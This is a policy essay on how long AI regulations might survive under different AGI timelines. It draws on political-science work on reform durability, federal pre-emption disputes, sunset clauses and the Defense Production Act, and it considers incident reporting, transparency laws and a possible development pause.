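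Opponents don't seem to have publicly cited slower AI progress as a reason in any of these disputes. The White House cited American leadership. CCIA complained about conflicting state rules and claimed, based on its own assumptions, that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. People on both sides cited fast progress. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia opposed the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to early signs of AI speeding up its own development and asks Congress to build on the state laws and then pre-empt them.

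So these disputes show that state laws face serious opposition even when AI is advancing quickly, but they don't show how the laws would fare after years of slow progress.

The arrival date also affects how much harm a temporary freeze on state rules could do. If a freeze began in January 2027 and AGI arrived in 2028, states could not pass new rules of the kind it covered until AGI had existed for a year or more. If AGI arrived in 2040, they would have ten years to catch up after the freeze ended. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow pre-emption only where Congress had passed strong rules of its own, and only for the specific risks those rules covered. That condition makes sense for any arrival date, because a weak federal law that permanently overrode the states could leave a gap until 2040 or beyond.

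### Who would defend an AI law

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms after politicians have taken credit for them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argues that a reform tends to last if it changes the interests and organisations around it in ways that make it hard to reverse. In 1986, Congress closed many tax loopholes and cut tax rates, but lobbyists won new loopholes over the following years. Millions of people each gained a little from the simpler tax code, so few had reason to organise to defend it.

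Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted much better. Airlines rebuilt their routes around hub airports, and Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares. Restoring the old system would have meant recreating the agency and undoing years of investment.

Biden's reporting rule had very little of this protection. The reports were confidential, so no journalists, researchers or insurers had come to rely on them. Companies had answered one survey and barely begun to build reporting systems. The bureau in charge worked mainly on export controls and would continue without the rule.

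A published safety framework has more potential defenders, because investors, customers and researchers can all use it, but most of them would miss it only slightly. Auditors in Illinois will care more, since the law will give them paid work from 2028. They could become the law's most reliable lobby, and would probably defend the audits whether or not they were useful.

If a pause in AI development works, nobody can identify the people it saved, while chipmakers, investors and AI companies know what they have lost. Voters can also react badly to paying first and benefiting later. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged many of them a new tax before most of the benefits began. They protested so strongly that Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

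Some people would support a pause for reasons other than safety, such as fear of losing their jobs. Companies with popular models might also like a ban on new ones, because it would protect them from competitors.

A transparency law should become harder to repeal after a few years, because companies will have already spent money on complying with it. Once a company has hired a team to write its reports, repeal saves it less money and lets new rivals avoid an expense it has already paid. OpenAI's wish to turn the state requirements into federal law fits this pattern, but it also shows that a company can support the requirements without wanting each state to keep its own version.

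Companies would oppose a pause most strongly at the beginning, when they had expensive computers that they couldn't use as planned. If the pause held, they would gradually sell the computers or put them to other uses, and researchers would find other work. The industry would then lobby less against the pause, but the public would be giving up more economic growth every year. If AGI was still far away, voters might turn against the pause just as the companies lost interest in fighting it.

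How long a law lasts also depends on the agency in charge of it. Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, has shown that some American agencies gained lasting independence by building good reputations and alliances that politicians were reluctant to offend. California sends its AI incident reports to an emergency office that will exist whatever happens to AI, but the office may neglect the reports in years of bad wildfires. New York's new AI office will be able to charge developers for its costs, which protects it from some budget cuts, but it works only on AI and depends on the law for its existence.

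A pause would require a much larger organisation, perhaps with thousands of inspectors in data centres and more people monitoring research. These staff would be strong supporters of the pause, but they would also have a personal interest in saying that the danger remained, which is a worry if their judgement helps decide when the pause ends.

### Several reasons for one rule

A law is less exposed to changing AGI forecasts if it also deals with other harms. Suppose legislators must renew a law, and there is a 40% chance that AGI worries them enough to do so. If the same law also guards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and each of those has its own 40% chance of being enough, the chance of renewal is:

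1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

The real gain would be smaller, because a long lull in AI progress would make all three dangers seem less pressing at once.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases where people accept a particular rule without agreeing on the principle behind it. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, for example, had very different ideas about where rights come from. Some AI policy researchers have proposed such agreements between people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about AGI. They think this approach suits cases where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon but a practical problem is urgent.

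Incident reporting is a good candidate for a law that outlasts the urgency behind it. A bank worried about hackers, a health official worried about engineered viruses and a researcher worried about rogue AI agents could all use the same reports without accepting each other's forecasts.

But this agreement can break down over details. People worried about fraud want the law to cover cheap models that criminals can run themselves, while people worried about AGI may want it to cover only a few frontier developers. A pause may also be hard to manage with such a broad coalition. Someone who wants to protect jobs, someone who objects to data centres and someone who fears extinction could all vote to start one, but they would disagree about what must happen before it ends.

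Giving one rule several justifications is also different from putting many rules into one package. Biden's order covered civil rights, workers and consumer protection as well as dangerous models, which gave more people a reason to support it but also gave opponents more to attack. Republicans objected to the order's "leftwing" ideas, and their remedy was to repeal all of it, including a reporting duty that the leading developers had been willing to accept. A short statute on incident reporting that listed several harms in its statement of purpose would give opponents less to attack.

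### Expiry dates and quiet years

An expiry date lets legislators correct a law based on a bad forecast, but the renewal vote may come when they are paying little attention to AI or are busy fighting about something else.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed even though it had broad support and hackers had not become less dangerous. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks with each other and the government. Congress gave it ten years. It expired at the end of September 2025, just as a budget dispute shut down much of the government, and Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily. The next summer, a House draft bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years also proposed extending the act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

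Legislators could reduce this risk by letting a law continue for one extra year if they failed to vote on it. They could also require the responsible agency to publish a review six months before the deadline, to give the debate some evidence. Whistleblower protection costs little in quiet years, so it probably doesn't need an expiry date. A pause needs one much more because it costs more every year, even though its supporters would risk losing the vote to renew it.

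### An emergency law that stayed

A law with an expiry date can also outlast the emergency that prompted it, as the Defense Production Act has. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to organise military production for the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but Congress has renewed the law repeatedly and widened its definition of "national defense" to include energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and space. The government used it during California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 to keep natural gas flowing to the state.

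Presidents of both parties have found the Defense Production Act useful, which helps to explain why its powers survive. George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that using the act to collect information from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans", but he signed the renewal that allowed it. In 2023, Biden based his AI reporting requirement on the same section of the act.

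Many people would be glad the law was still there for Biden to use. But if Congress gave officials the power to halt AI training in 2027 and AGI took until 2040, a president in the 2030s could inherit that power with a much looser definition of danger. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit what officials may use the power for as well as how long they may keep it, and refuse to widen the purpose at each renewal.
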